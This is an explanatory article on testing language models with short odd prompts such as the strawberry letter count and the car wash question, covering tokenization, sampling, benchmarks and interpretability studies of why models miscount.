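# Testing language models with short, unusual prompts

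## What is a short odd prompt, and what does it test?

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user types some text, called a prompt, and the model writes a reply. The best models write working software and solve hard mathematical problems, but users have found short questions that most people answer at once and capable models get wrong. Two of these questions became widely known.

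One short, odd prompt asks how many r's there are in "strawberry". The correct answer is three, and the typical wrong answer is two. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) recall in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that even the largest models kept answering two.

The other prompt comes from somebody who wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but many models recommend walking. Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers, polled 35 models for *I Want to Wash My Car*, and 22 chose walking while 12 chose driving. GPT-5.4 Mini called walking "simpler, quicker overall, and more sensible than driving".

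Both questions are probes, short prompts that someone picks to see whether a model fails in a particular way. A probe is a sentence or two long, so anyone can type it and check the answer. It requires no special knowledge, and most people get it right, though rarely all of them. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" when the polling firm Rapidata showed them the car wash question and two buttons.

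The way prompts are selected limits what a collection of them can show. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list 157 tests of GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out those the game handled well. GPT-3 then succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers on 16. Marcus and Davis rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless", because the totals depend on which prompts they kept. Using prompts to draw out forbidden content is a different activity, which Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024) discuss as jailbreak attacks in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*.

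The practice began in earnest with GPT-3. In July 2020 Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a list of questions that ranged from the weight of a toaster to nonsense. Marcus and Davis (2020) followed in August with an article in MIT Technology Review based on their 157 tests. By 2024 people were asking models the strawberry question. *REL* (2024) used it to compare two small models, and *The First Impression Problem* (2025) still used it a year later. The car wash question spread across social media in February 2026, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). By July, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had built a set of 1,145 questions on the same pattern in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*

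### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model receives a prompt as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Developers commonly build the vocabulary by starting with single characters, merging the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new token, and repeating this step until the list reaches the size they want. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries.

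Tokenizers therefore tend to give common strings their own token and split less common ones into pieces. Rabe and colleagues show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The split changes with capitalization, a preceding space and adjacent punctuation. The variants of "strawberry" that they list use 22 different tokens, and "apple" occurs 11 times in the vocabulary. The model receives a short sequence of numbers and must have learned in training which letters each number stands for, which is one cause of letter miscounts.

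The model also produces its reply as tokens. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which is higher the better that token would continue the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds this token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can get different answers.

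A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the top of the list. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing by a small $T$ stretches the gaps between scores, and dividing by a large one shrinks them. Neo4j, a database company, works through a case with three candidate words in its course material on generative AI:

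| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes the words' odds but not their order. At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest score. According to *Temperature*, a documentation page from the developer Cohere, a prompt will then always produce the same output. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, warns that the output may still vary. That warning is the safer guide for models that run on shared servers, because the scores can shift slightly with conditions on the machines. Testers can't always choose the temperature. Real Python adds that, for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0.

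Because replies are sampled, a model can get the same probe right in one run and wrong in another. Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question once, then ten more times. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single call but right on six of the ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on four of the ten. Its correct replies explained that the car had to be at the car wash, while the others discussed how short the distance was. A screenshot shows only one reply, so a model is better described by its failure rate, the share of repeated runs it gets wrong.

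A low temperature does not reveal a model's "real" answer. Suppose a model gives "walk" a probability of 60% and "drive" 40%. At temperature 0 it will answer "walk" practically every time, so a tester cannot distinguish it from a model that gives "walk" 99%. Marcus and Davis ran most of their prompts at both temperature 0 and 0.7, and neither setting was reliably better. In a story about drinking juice with bleach in it, GPT-3 sensibly put the drinker in hospital at temperature 0, but at 0.7 it had the drinker take another gulp and find that it tasted fine. When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half at temperature 0 and taking the table apart at 0.7.

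### Reasoning mode, tools and system prompts

In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It still produces one token at a time, but the later tokens are also based on those steps. This usually helps with counting letters, because spelling a word out with hyphens separates its letters.

Going through a word letter by letter does not always make a model count reliably. *The First Impression Problem* reproduces a reasoning text in which the model correctly finds the r's in "strawberry" at positions 3, 8 and 9, and then writes, "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". It recounts several times before settling on three. The small model in *REL* spelled the word correctly, listed the r's as "R-R-Y", counted two, checked the spelling again and still answered two.

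Tools are other programs that a model can call while it works, such as a calculator, a web search or an interpreter that runs code. In Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the model wrote a correct line of Ruby, a programming language, for counting the X's in a list. But when asked to count the X's in a list of eight numbers, it answered two, when there were none. GPT-3 could not run its own code, which would have given the right count. Tools later filled this gap. A chat assistant that can run code may pass the same probe, but its success then reflects the whole system, of which the model is one part.

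A system prompt is standing text that the operator of a service places before whatever the user types. Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps on a page called *System Prompts*. They can include instructions that help the model answer known test questions. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes one version in which Anthropic told Claude to number each letter before giving a count, and interprets this as one of several instructions meant to foil familiar "gotchas". While such an instruction was in place, anyone who asked the strawberry question in the app was testing the model with that help. A programmer could test the model alone by querying it directly, without the system prompt.

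The text that accompanies a question can greatly change how often a model answers it correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model was never right without a system prompt, and giving it a role did not help. Details about the user's car and its location raised the score to 30%, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%.

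However, the gain was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the same four-part instruction produced the right answer in 100 of 100 runs when used on its own. Inside a long system prompt like those in commercial products, it produced the right answer in none of 20 runs with one version of the prompt and in 6 of 20 with another. A report that a model fails the car wash question is therefore incomplete unless it gives the system prompt or states that there was none.

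### Benchmarks and minimal pairs

Developers and researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is normally a percentage. Rabe and colleagues made a small benchmark for spelling. Of its 5,000 items, the last 100 ask for a word spelled backwards, and the rest ask how many times a letter occurs in a word or which letter is at a given position. An answer counts only if it matches the expected one exactly, ignoring capitalization. A small model they had built got 12.6% of the counting items right, and 27.4% after they added spelling information to its tokens, a difference that one question about "strawberry" could not have measured.

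Exact matching can grade answers that are a number or a letter. Free text needs a judge, often another model. For a benchmark of 500 everyday questions like the car wash one, Li and colleagues sampled every prompt ten times at temperature 0.7 and had a model grade the replies. Two people who checked 300 of the grades agreed with 89.7% of them. That agreement is respectable, but about one grade in ten is still open to dispute, so small gaps between models on such a benchmark deserve some caution.

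A model can also answer a single prompt correctly out of habit, a problem that minimal pairs address. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one small fact that changes the right answer. In Li and colleagues' example, the person goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, so the right answer becomes "walk". A model that accounts for why the car matters will answer "drive" to the original question and "walk" to this one, while a model that habitually recommends driving will answer "drive" to both.

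The two versions of a question must be closely matched, because a change in length or tone may itself change the answer. Li and colleagues required that the two versions differ by no more than two words in length and share most of their characters, and that human raters prefer opposite actions in them. Replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp meets that standard. They also audited 100 looser rewrites from their own 500-question benchmark and found that four met it.

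### What a wrong answer can reveal

A model may get a probe wrong because it lacks the knowledge, or because it is continuing the kind of story the prompt resembles. In one of Marcus and Davis's tests, somebody pours grape juice into cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis comment that GPT-3 seems to assume grape juice is a poison. That may be so, but the passage is also written like the opening of a poisoning story, and GPT-3 was built to continue texts. Asking it directly whether grape juice is poisonous would have helped to separate the two explanations.

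In other cases the model has the knowledge but does not use it. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash anyway, and then chose walking. Similarly, the small model that spelled "strawberry" correctly still counted two r's. Wu and colleagues looked for this systematically. After a model had gone along with an impossible task, they asked about the relevant fact separately and often got the right answer. The distinction matters for repairing the fault, because adding facts to the training data will do little for a model that already has them, whereas changing how it approaches the question may do a lot, as Jo's figures suggest.

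The remaining possibility is that the model interpreted the question differently from its author. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the car's owner to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Wunderlich objects that the car is at home. Nearly everybody would assume this, but the question doesn't include that detail, and the advice would be sound if the car were already at the car wash. Adding the sentence "My car is at home" rules out that reading, so if the model still recommends walking, the ambiguity doesn't explain the answer.

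## Why do models that solve hard problems miscount letters?

The strawberry question is hard to misread, so a wrong answer has to come from the way the model handles the word. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer hides the letters, which it does, but models also miscount when they receive every letter separately. Two studies from 2026 found that some small models seem to hold a usable count in their internal state and still answer with a different number.

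### What the model receives

According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, different models use different encodings, the rules for turning text into tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into three tokens, which the model receives as the numbers 496 ("str"), 675 ("aw") and 15717 ("berry"). The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) takes these numbers from OpenAI's visualization tool, where anyone can check them.

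GPT-4o, a later model, can receive the word "strawberry" as a single token. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight tokens that GPT-4o receives for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" The seventh is " strawberry", including the space before it, and its number is 101830.

How a word is split into tokens depends on the model and on whether a space comes directly before the word. Without the space, GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into three pieces, which Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) give as "st", "raw" and "berry" in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* Putting the word in quotation marks is enough to remove the space, so two versions of the question that look the same to a person can reach the model as different tokens.

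Running a tokenizer is safer than copying a split from a publication. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the pieces of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", with one, one and two r's. Those pieces spell "strrawberry", which has four r's instead of three.

The number 101830 doesn't indicate which letters the word contains, so the model must have learned from its training text either that this token has three r's or how it is spelled. If it has learned the spelling, it can write the letters out and count them. If the word is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model must know how many r's each piece has (one, zero and two) and add them. The LessWrong post first described memorizing "three R's" as the only way to get the answer. Its writer withdrew this as too strong after commenters pointed out that a model could work out a token's spelling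 from the misspellings, words in capitals and computer code that cuts words apart in its training text.

Rare tokens offer fewer such clues. The post's example is "riedenheit", a fragment of the German word "Zufriedenheit" (contentment) that is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary. When a commenter asked ChatGPT to spell the fragment, with quotation marks around it, ChatGPT spelled "Zufriedenheit" instead. Without the quotation marks, the tokenizer split the fragment into " r", "ieden" and "heit", and ChatGPT spelled it correctly. The commenter tried each version only once, so the evidence is weak, but the letters were the same both times, and the result is what we would expect if the tokens were the obstacle.

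### Testing the explanations

One possible explanation is that the letters are hidden from the model, but there are others. A model might be bad at counting even when it has the letters. The training data might contain too few examples of the word, or too little text about letters in general. Researchers have tested all these explanations, mostly on models from 2024 or earlier. The scores are out of date, but the pattern of errors still helps to distinguish between the explanations.

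Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 words, drawn at random from a list of about a third of a million, and asked them to count each letter in each word. A model failed on a word if it got any letter's count wrong. GPT-4o did best, failing on 17% of the words, while four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed on 63% to 74%. They then correlated the errors with various properties of the words. The table gives the range of correlations across the eight models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

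| Property of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are, on average | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

In the first row, models did no better on common words, which is strong evidence that they don't answer by remembering facts about familiar words. Repeated letters are the best predictor of an error, and "strawberry" is the harder kind of word because it has three r's. Models usually undercounted letters that occur two or three times, which fits the well-known answer that "strawberry" has two r's.

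Fu and colleagues tested the tokenizer's role directly by comparing letters that occur twice within one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The error rates were similar, and the models seldom reported letters that were not in the word. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can identify the letters but fail at counting them.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The tokenizer hides both which letters a token contains and how many times each occurs, and a model might have learned only the first. It would then recognize the r in "berry" but miss that there are two, and its errors would look much like the ones in the study.

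In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tried to make the letters fully visible to the models. For each of 500 words, they asked models to count a given letter, say whether a string such as "raw" is part of the word, give the word's length, and count its different letters. Meta's Llama 3 solved 78.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, but answered only 34.6% of the letter-count questions correctly. GPT-4o scored between 82.4% and 92.0% on the four tasks.

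Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters in some trials, and in others overrode the tokenizer so that each letter arrived as its own token. Neither change brought a noticeable improvement, and some models did worse. This suggests that tokens hiding the letters is not the only reason models miscount.

Uzan and Pinter (2026), who introduced a large benchmark of letter questions in *CHARBENCH*, object that inserted characters make the input longer and unlike the model's training text, which may cause new errors that cancel out the benefit. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a similar point about giving single letters to a model that learned from larger tokens, comparing the model to a person blind from birth who does not see normally right after an operation to restore sight.

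The objection has some force, but another of Xu and Ma's experiments weakens it. They asked models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, first in ordinary text and then split into single characters. Accuracy dropped only slightly. Models that can follow a whole review one letter at a time should be able to recognize the letters in one word, yet they still miscounted those letters.

Xu and Ma also use the film reviews to reject the idea that training data contains too little about letters, but this argument is weaker. The experiment shows that models can read text in an unfamiliar form, but it doesn't show whether they have had enough practice counting letters, since a model could easily have one skill without the other.

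Another explanation, from a theoretical study by Yehudai and colleagues (2024), is that the size of a model's internal representation limits how many different characters it can count. Xu and Ma tested this by varying the number of different letters in words of fixed length, and the length of words with a fixed number of different letters. The number of different letters had no clear effect, but accuracy fell as words grew from ten letters upwards.

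CharBench looks for the tokenizer's influence without altering the words. Uzan and Pinter took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a collection of ordinary text, and asked seven models for a bare number in reply. An earlier benchmark, *CUTE* by Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), had covered spelling and letter edits, but mostly with common words that form a single token, which leaves little variation in tokens to study. The CharBench questions fall into four types:

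| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does a letter last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The type of question made famous by "strawberry" was thus the easiest of the four. Errors on it had little to do with the number of tokens. On average, the correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens was −0.05, compared with −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count. For GPT-4o, the number of tokens was almost unrelated to accuracy.

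On questions about a letter's position, however, GPT-4o did worse the longer the token that contained the letter. This correlation, about −0.25, was the strongest that Uzan and Pinter found for that model, but it is modest, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in correct answers. For the average of the seven models, other properties mattered more. The questions also number the first letter 0, so a model that located the letter but counted from 1 would be marked wrong. The result still makes sense, because a model can identify that a token contains an e without identifying the e as its fifth letter, and a longer token has more places where the letter could be.

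### Looking for the count inside a model

Two studies from 2026 examine how a model computes its answer, whereas the studies so far only compare questions with answers. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at one position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into scores for the next token.

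In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the most probable next token as its answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so random guessing would be right a third of the time, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost regardless of the word, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

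Datta and colleagues then checked whether the correct count could be read from the hidden state. For each letter and each layer they trained a simple classifier, which predicts the count $\hat{y}$ from the hidden state $h$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \,(Wh)_c$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each possible count $c$. The classifier multiplies the hidden state by this table and picks the count with the highest result. Its training data did not include the test words, so it could not have memorized them. At the last token of the word, it was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words that the model went on to get wrong. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the classifier's accuracy was lower but still far above the model's own.

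This shows that the count can be worked out from the hidden state, but it is less clear that the model has done the counting. The researchers trained the classifier on thousands of words labelled with the correct count, and it may have learned to add up letter information that the model never adds up. Datta and colleagues write that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally", which is a stronger claim than a successful classifier can support.

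To follow the answer through the layers, they applied a technique called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state partway through the model and converts it into token scores, as if the remaining layers did not exist. They measured the gap between the answer the model eventually gave and the correct one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct count})$$

In about 100 cases with wrong answers, the last layers widened the gap between the wrong answer and the correct count. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last layer's attention and MLP widened it by about 9 and 8 percentage points, and the previous layer's MLP added another 4. In the Llama model of the same size, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. The effect varied a lot from case to case. Datta and colleagues call it suppression because the late layers strengthen a stock answer such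 as "1" relative to the correct count.

They also used activation patching, which tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. The researchers run a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" and save the hidden states. They run it again with a different word, "ada", and overwrite one hidden state with the saved version. If that part carries the relevant information, the model should move back towards the answer for "apple". They express the movement as a share of the full difference:

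$$R = \frac{s_{\text{overwritten}} - s_{\text{ada}}}{s_{\text{apple}} - s_{\text{ada}}}$$

Here $R$ is that share, and each $s$ is the score of the correct count for "apple" minus the average score of its two strongest rivals, in the run shown by the label. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for the correct answer, and a negative value means that the patch reduced it further. No single attention component carried the letter information to the end of the prompt. Effects of less than 5% appeared in many layers, while one attention component in Qwen's last layer had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which is consistent with suppression. However, Datta and colleagues could use only prompts on which the model already preferred the correct count, so the test is less informative about the failures.

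Venkatesh (2026) tested a simpler kind of counting in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how often it appears. Each "apple" is one token, so the task doesn't depend on letters hidden inside tokens. Of the five small models tested, only the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered correctly. Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion both answered 8, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion answered 14.

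Venkatesh trained a regression, a formula that predicts a number, to read the length of the list from the hidden state. In the smallest Llama, it accounted for more than 99% of the variation at every layer after the input. The logit lens showed the wrong answer taking over in that model's fourteenth layer, where the leading number was 12 on entry and 8 after the MLP. The same change happened for every list length that Venkatesh tested between 8 and 15, so this MLP was not responding to the actual count. In all three models that failed, the wrong answer became fixed between 85% and 93% of the way through the layers.

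The regression could have predicted the count from the length of the prompt, since a longer list also makes a longer prompt. Venkatesh trained it on just 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15, so the results don't show whether it relied on the number of apples or the length of the prompt. Prompts with the same number of apples but different amounts of other text would separate the two.

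Switching off the MLP gave mixed results. In the smallest Llama, the answer for ten apples stayed at 8, and for twelve it changed from 8 to 16. If the block had only been covering up the correct number, that number would probably have appeared, but it never did. In the larger Llama, Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average from prompts that listed ten different words. The model then answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10 and 12. This is better evidence that the block was overriding something close to the right count. The replacement may have influenced the result, though, because this model's usual answer for ten different words is 11.

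The larger Llama also counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. Commas did not help the smallest Llama. Venkatesh reports contradictory results for the smallest Qwen. In the main table, it counted correctly with commas, but in the appendix, no separator helped.

In both studies, the models have information about the count, but a late part of the model pushes the answer towards a habitual number. The studies disagree about where this happens and whether larger models do better. Datta and colleagues found most of the suppression in the last two layers, partly in attention, and no improvement in larger models. Venkatesh found it somewhat earlier, in the MLPs. Within the Qwen family, the two larger models did not have the problem, but the larger Llama did. These differences may be due to the tasks, since one study tested counting letters within a word and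 the other tested counting whole words. Neither study included a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so their explanation may not apply to the leading commercial models.

### What the remedies add

To count letters correctly, a model needs access to the letters and a reliable way of counting them. The remedies differ in which of these they provide, so they are useful for further testing the explanations.

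A model asked to spell out a word retrieves the letters from memory and writes them as separate tokens. A commenter on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* told GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to write "strawberry" one letter per line and keep a running count of the r's. It correctly counted three. Besides bringing out the letters, the instruction broke the counting into ten easy steps. When Xu and Ma supplied separated letters without asking for any steps, accuracy did not improve. The method also relies on the model's memory of the spelling, which can fail for a rare token such as "riedenheit".

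When a model reasons, it produces such steps without detailed instructions. Xu and Ma compared four ways of getting a model to reason before it answers. One asked for intermediate steps. Another, called self-consistency, sampled several lines of reasoning and took the most common answer. All four raised accuracy on every task, self-consistency most reliably, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. Xu and Ma gave the model no new information about spelling, so GPT-4o must already have had what it needed for these words. A reasoning mode makes these steps a standard part of the reply, but they can still go wrong, as the miscount in *REL* showed.

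Running code avoids both difficulties. A program receives the word as a string of characters and counts them exactly. In Python, a programming language, this takes a single instruction:

`"strawberry".count("r")`

Models that Xu and Ma chose for their programming ability solved the tasks perfectly when asked to write Python. When asked the same questions in plain English, they failed to carry out the counting procedure that they could write as code. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* points out that someone also has to realize the question calls for code. A user who asks for code has therefore already supplied part of the solution.

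Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several thousand words, each labeled with its number of r's, and tested it on 7,790 others. They repeated this with the letters a and m. The table shows how often each version was wrong.

| Version of GPT-4o | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
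| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That can't be the full explanation, because training on r also removed most of the errors on m, and knowing the number of r's in a token doesn't help with counting m's. The model seems to have learned something about counting letters in general, or about when to use the knowledge of spelling it already had. But training on r or m didn't reduce the errors on a, and nobody has explained why.

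These results also suggest that missing training data contributes to the problem. Training on a few thousand examples nearly eliminated the errors for the letter in question. Similarly, when Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on letter counts with the reasoning written out, its score rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But the same training lowered its score for counting different letters from 57.8% to 35.0%, and made it slightly worse at school mathematics and at following instructions.

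Developers can also change the tokens. An old proposal, BPE dropout, is to cut some words at random into unusual pieces during training, so that the model sees the same word in several forms. This might help, because Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), whose work Uzan and Pinter discuss, found that the numbers representing tokens contain information about individual letters. They attributed this to tokenizers cutting related words in different ways. Another approach is to add spelling information to tokens, as Rabe and colleagues did. This gave their small model better access to letters, but it still miscounted most of the time.

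A model could also process text one character at a time. Since a token covers four characters on average, this would make texts about four times as long and increase the computation accordingly. Developers have changed how tokenizers split numbers, where the benefit is greater. Older tokenizers split long numbers at irregular places, which made arithmetic harder, while newer ones use groups of a fixed length.

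| Remedy | Source of the letters | Source of the counting procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the letters in the prompt | The user | The model, without help |
| Asking for a spelling with a running count | The model's memory | The user's instruction |
| Reasoning mode | The model's memory | Steps the model writes |
| Running code | The text given to the program | The program |
| Fine-tuning on letter counts | Training examples, in part | Training examples, in part |
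| Changing the tokens | The new tokens or training | The model, without help |

### Does the question test only the tokenizer?

The tokenizer alone cannot explain why GPT-4o miscounted the r's in "strawberry", because GPT-4o could count them correctly with the same tokenizer when prompted to reason. People often dismiss the question as a test of only the tokenizer, arguing that a model that cannot see letters is no more to blame for miscounting them than a person who has only heard a word is for misspelling it. The comparison is a good one, but a person who has only heard "strawberry" can usually still recall the spelling and count the r's, as GPT-4o could when it reasoned.

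Models can also miscount items that are not hidden inside tokens. Three of the models in Venkatesh's study failed on a list of apples in which every item was a visible token. The tokenizer probably still contributes, though. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (trained to follow requests) appears in both of the 2026 studies. It counted ten apples correctly but answered "1" to almost every question about letters. The prompts differed in other ways too, but a model that can count ten visible items should not struggle to count three letters unless the letters are harder to access.

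The letter question therefore tests whether the model has learned the spelling, whether it can count, and whether it works through the word instead of giving the first number that seems likely. A single wrong answer doesn't show which of these went wrong, but follow-up questions can help. A tester can ask for the spelling, then give the letters separately and ask for the count, and finally repeat the original question with an instruction to number each letter. If the model spells the word correctly but miscounts the separated letters, the tokenizer is a poor explanation for the miscount.

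The tester should also use words other than "strawberry". Uzan and Pinter found that different models miscounted letters in largely different words, so "strawberry" is not especially good at revealing that a model cannot count. The example is also so famous that the answer may have been in a model's training data. One commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that Claude had improved on "strawberry" but not on similar questions about other words.

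## Why do models answer a familiar riddle when the question has been changed?

The question about counting letters in "strawberry" has become so familiar that a model may answer it correctly without counting. Familiarity can also hurt performance when someone changes a well-known riddle so that its answer becomes obvious, because the model may still work through the solution to the original.

### A river crossing with a bigger boat

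*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about four people who want to cross a river. Alex weighs 90 kg, Brook 80 kg, Chris 60 kg and Dusty 40 kg. They have 20 kg of supplies, and their boat carries up to 100 kg. The task is to find the smallest number of crossings.

The puzzle takes some thought, because Chris and Dusty are the only two people who can share the boat. They cross together, Dusty brings the boat back, Alex crosses alone, and Chris brings the boat back. Those four crossings move one heavy person. Four more move Brook, who can take the supplies along, and Chris and Dusty then cross together, for a total of nine crossings.

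Malek and colleagues then raised the boat's limit to 300 kg and changed nothing else. The people and supplies together weigh 290 kg, so everybody fits and the answer is one. Unlike the car wash question, the puzzle states everything the answer depends on.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, correctly added the weights and noted that the total, 290 kg, was within the limit. It continued, "but they can't all go at once because the boat can only carry 300kg". Its answer was five crossings: Chris and Dusty went over, Dusty came back, Alex and Brook went over, Chris came back, and Chris and Dusty went over with the supplies.

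Five is wrong for both versions of the puzzle. The model did use the new limit, since it had Alex and Brook cross together, which they couldn't do in the small boat. But it kept the trips back and forth that only the small boat requires. Sometimes a model gives the old answer unchanged. In another classic puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers, each person opening or closing some of them according to a rule, and ten lockers end up open. Malek and colleagues stopped the puzzle after the second person, when the first has opened every locker and the second has closed every other one. That leaves 50 open, but a Gemini model still answered ten.

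### Why a common answer can beat the right one

A language model learns by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. In that text, a solution with many crossings usually follows the river puzzle. Changing one number leaves nearly all of the familiar wording in place, and that wording is most of what makes the familiar solution a likely continuation.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, developed this idea into predictions that they could test. Autoregression is the prediction of each word from the words before it. The "embers" are the traces that this training leaves when people use the model for something else, such as arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues describe the model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input, and rewrite it with Bayes' rule:

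$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the question, and the second measures how common that output is in general. If a question has only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so how common the answers are should not matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is never perfect, so some wrong answers get a small value above zero. Suppose the right answer fits nine times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is twenty times more common. The product of the two factors is then more than twice as large for the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

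The 2023 paper "Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty, and better when the correct answer is common text than when it is rare. It predicted that the wording of the input would matter too, but less. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding rot-13, a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. A person who can decode one rot-13 message can decode any other, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when they were ordinary sentences and 13% when they were jumbled words. When reversing a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was not.

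Both models were also much better at decoding rot-13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, than a shift of two places, which is about 60 times rarer in internet text. In one case, GPT-4 was asked to undo a shift of 12 places and turned a remark about something that had not been planned from the beginning into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The tokenizer is unlikely to explain these errors, because both models could spell more than 99% of the 1,000 single-token words that McCoy and colleagues gave them.

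Models can also give a familiar answer instead of the correct one when they count. GPT-4 counted a row of 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, so this error resembles the stock answers that small models give when they count letters.

McCoy and colleagues caution that these results show some questions are harder for a model than others, not that it can't answer the harder ones. Asking the models to work step by step made them much better at decoding, but the common shifts and ordinary sentences remained easier. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

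The idea may also explain a well-known error from 2024, when models asked to compare 9.11 and 9.9 said that 9.11 was larger. In software versions and numbered document sections, 9.11 does come after 9.9, so the training text often supports the wrong answer. The error alone cannot confirm this guess, but a tester could check it by writing 9.90 instead of 9.9, or by saying that the numbers are prices.

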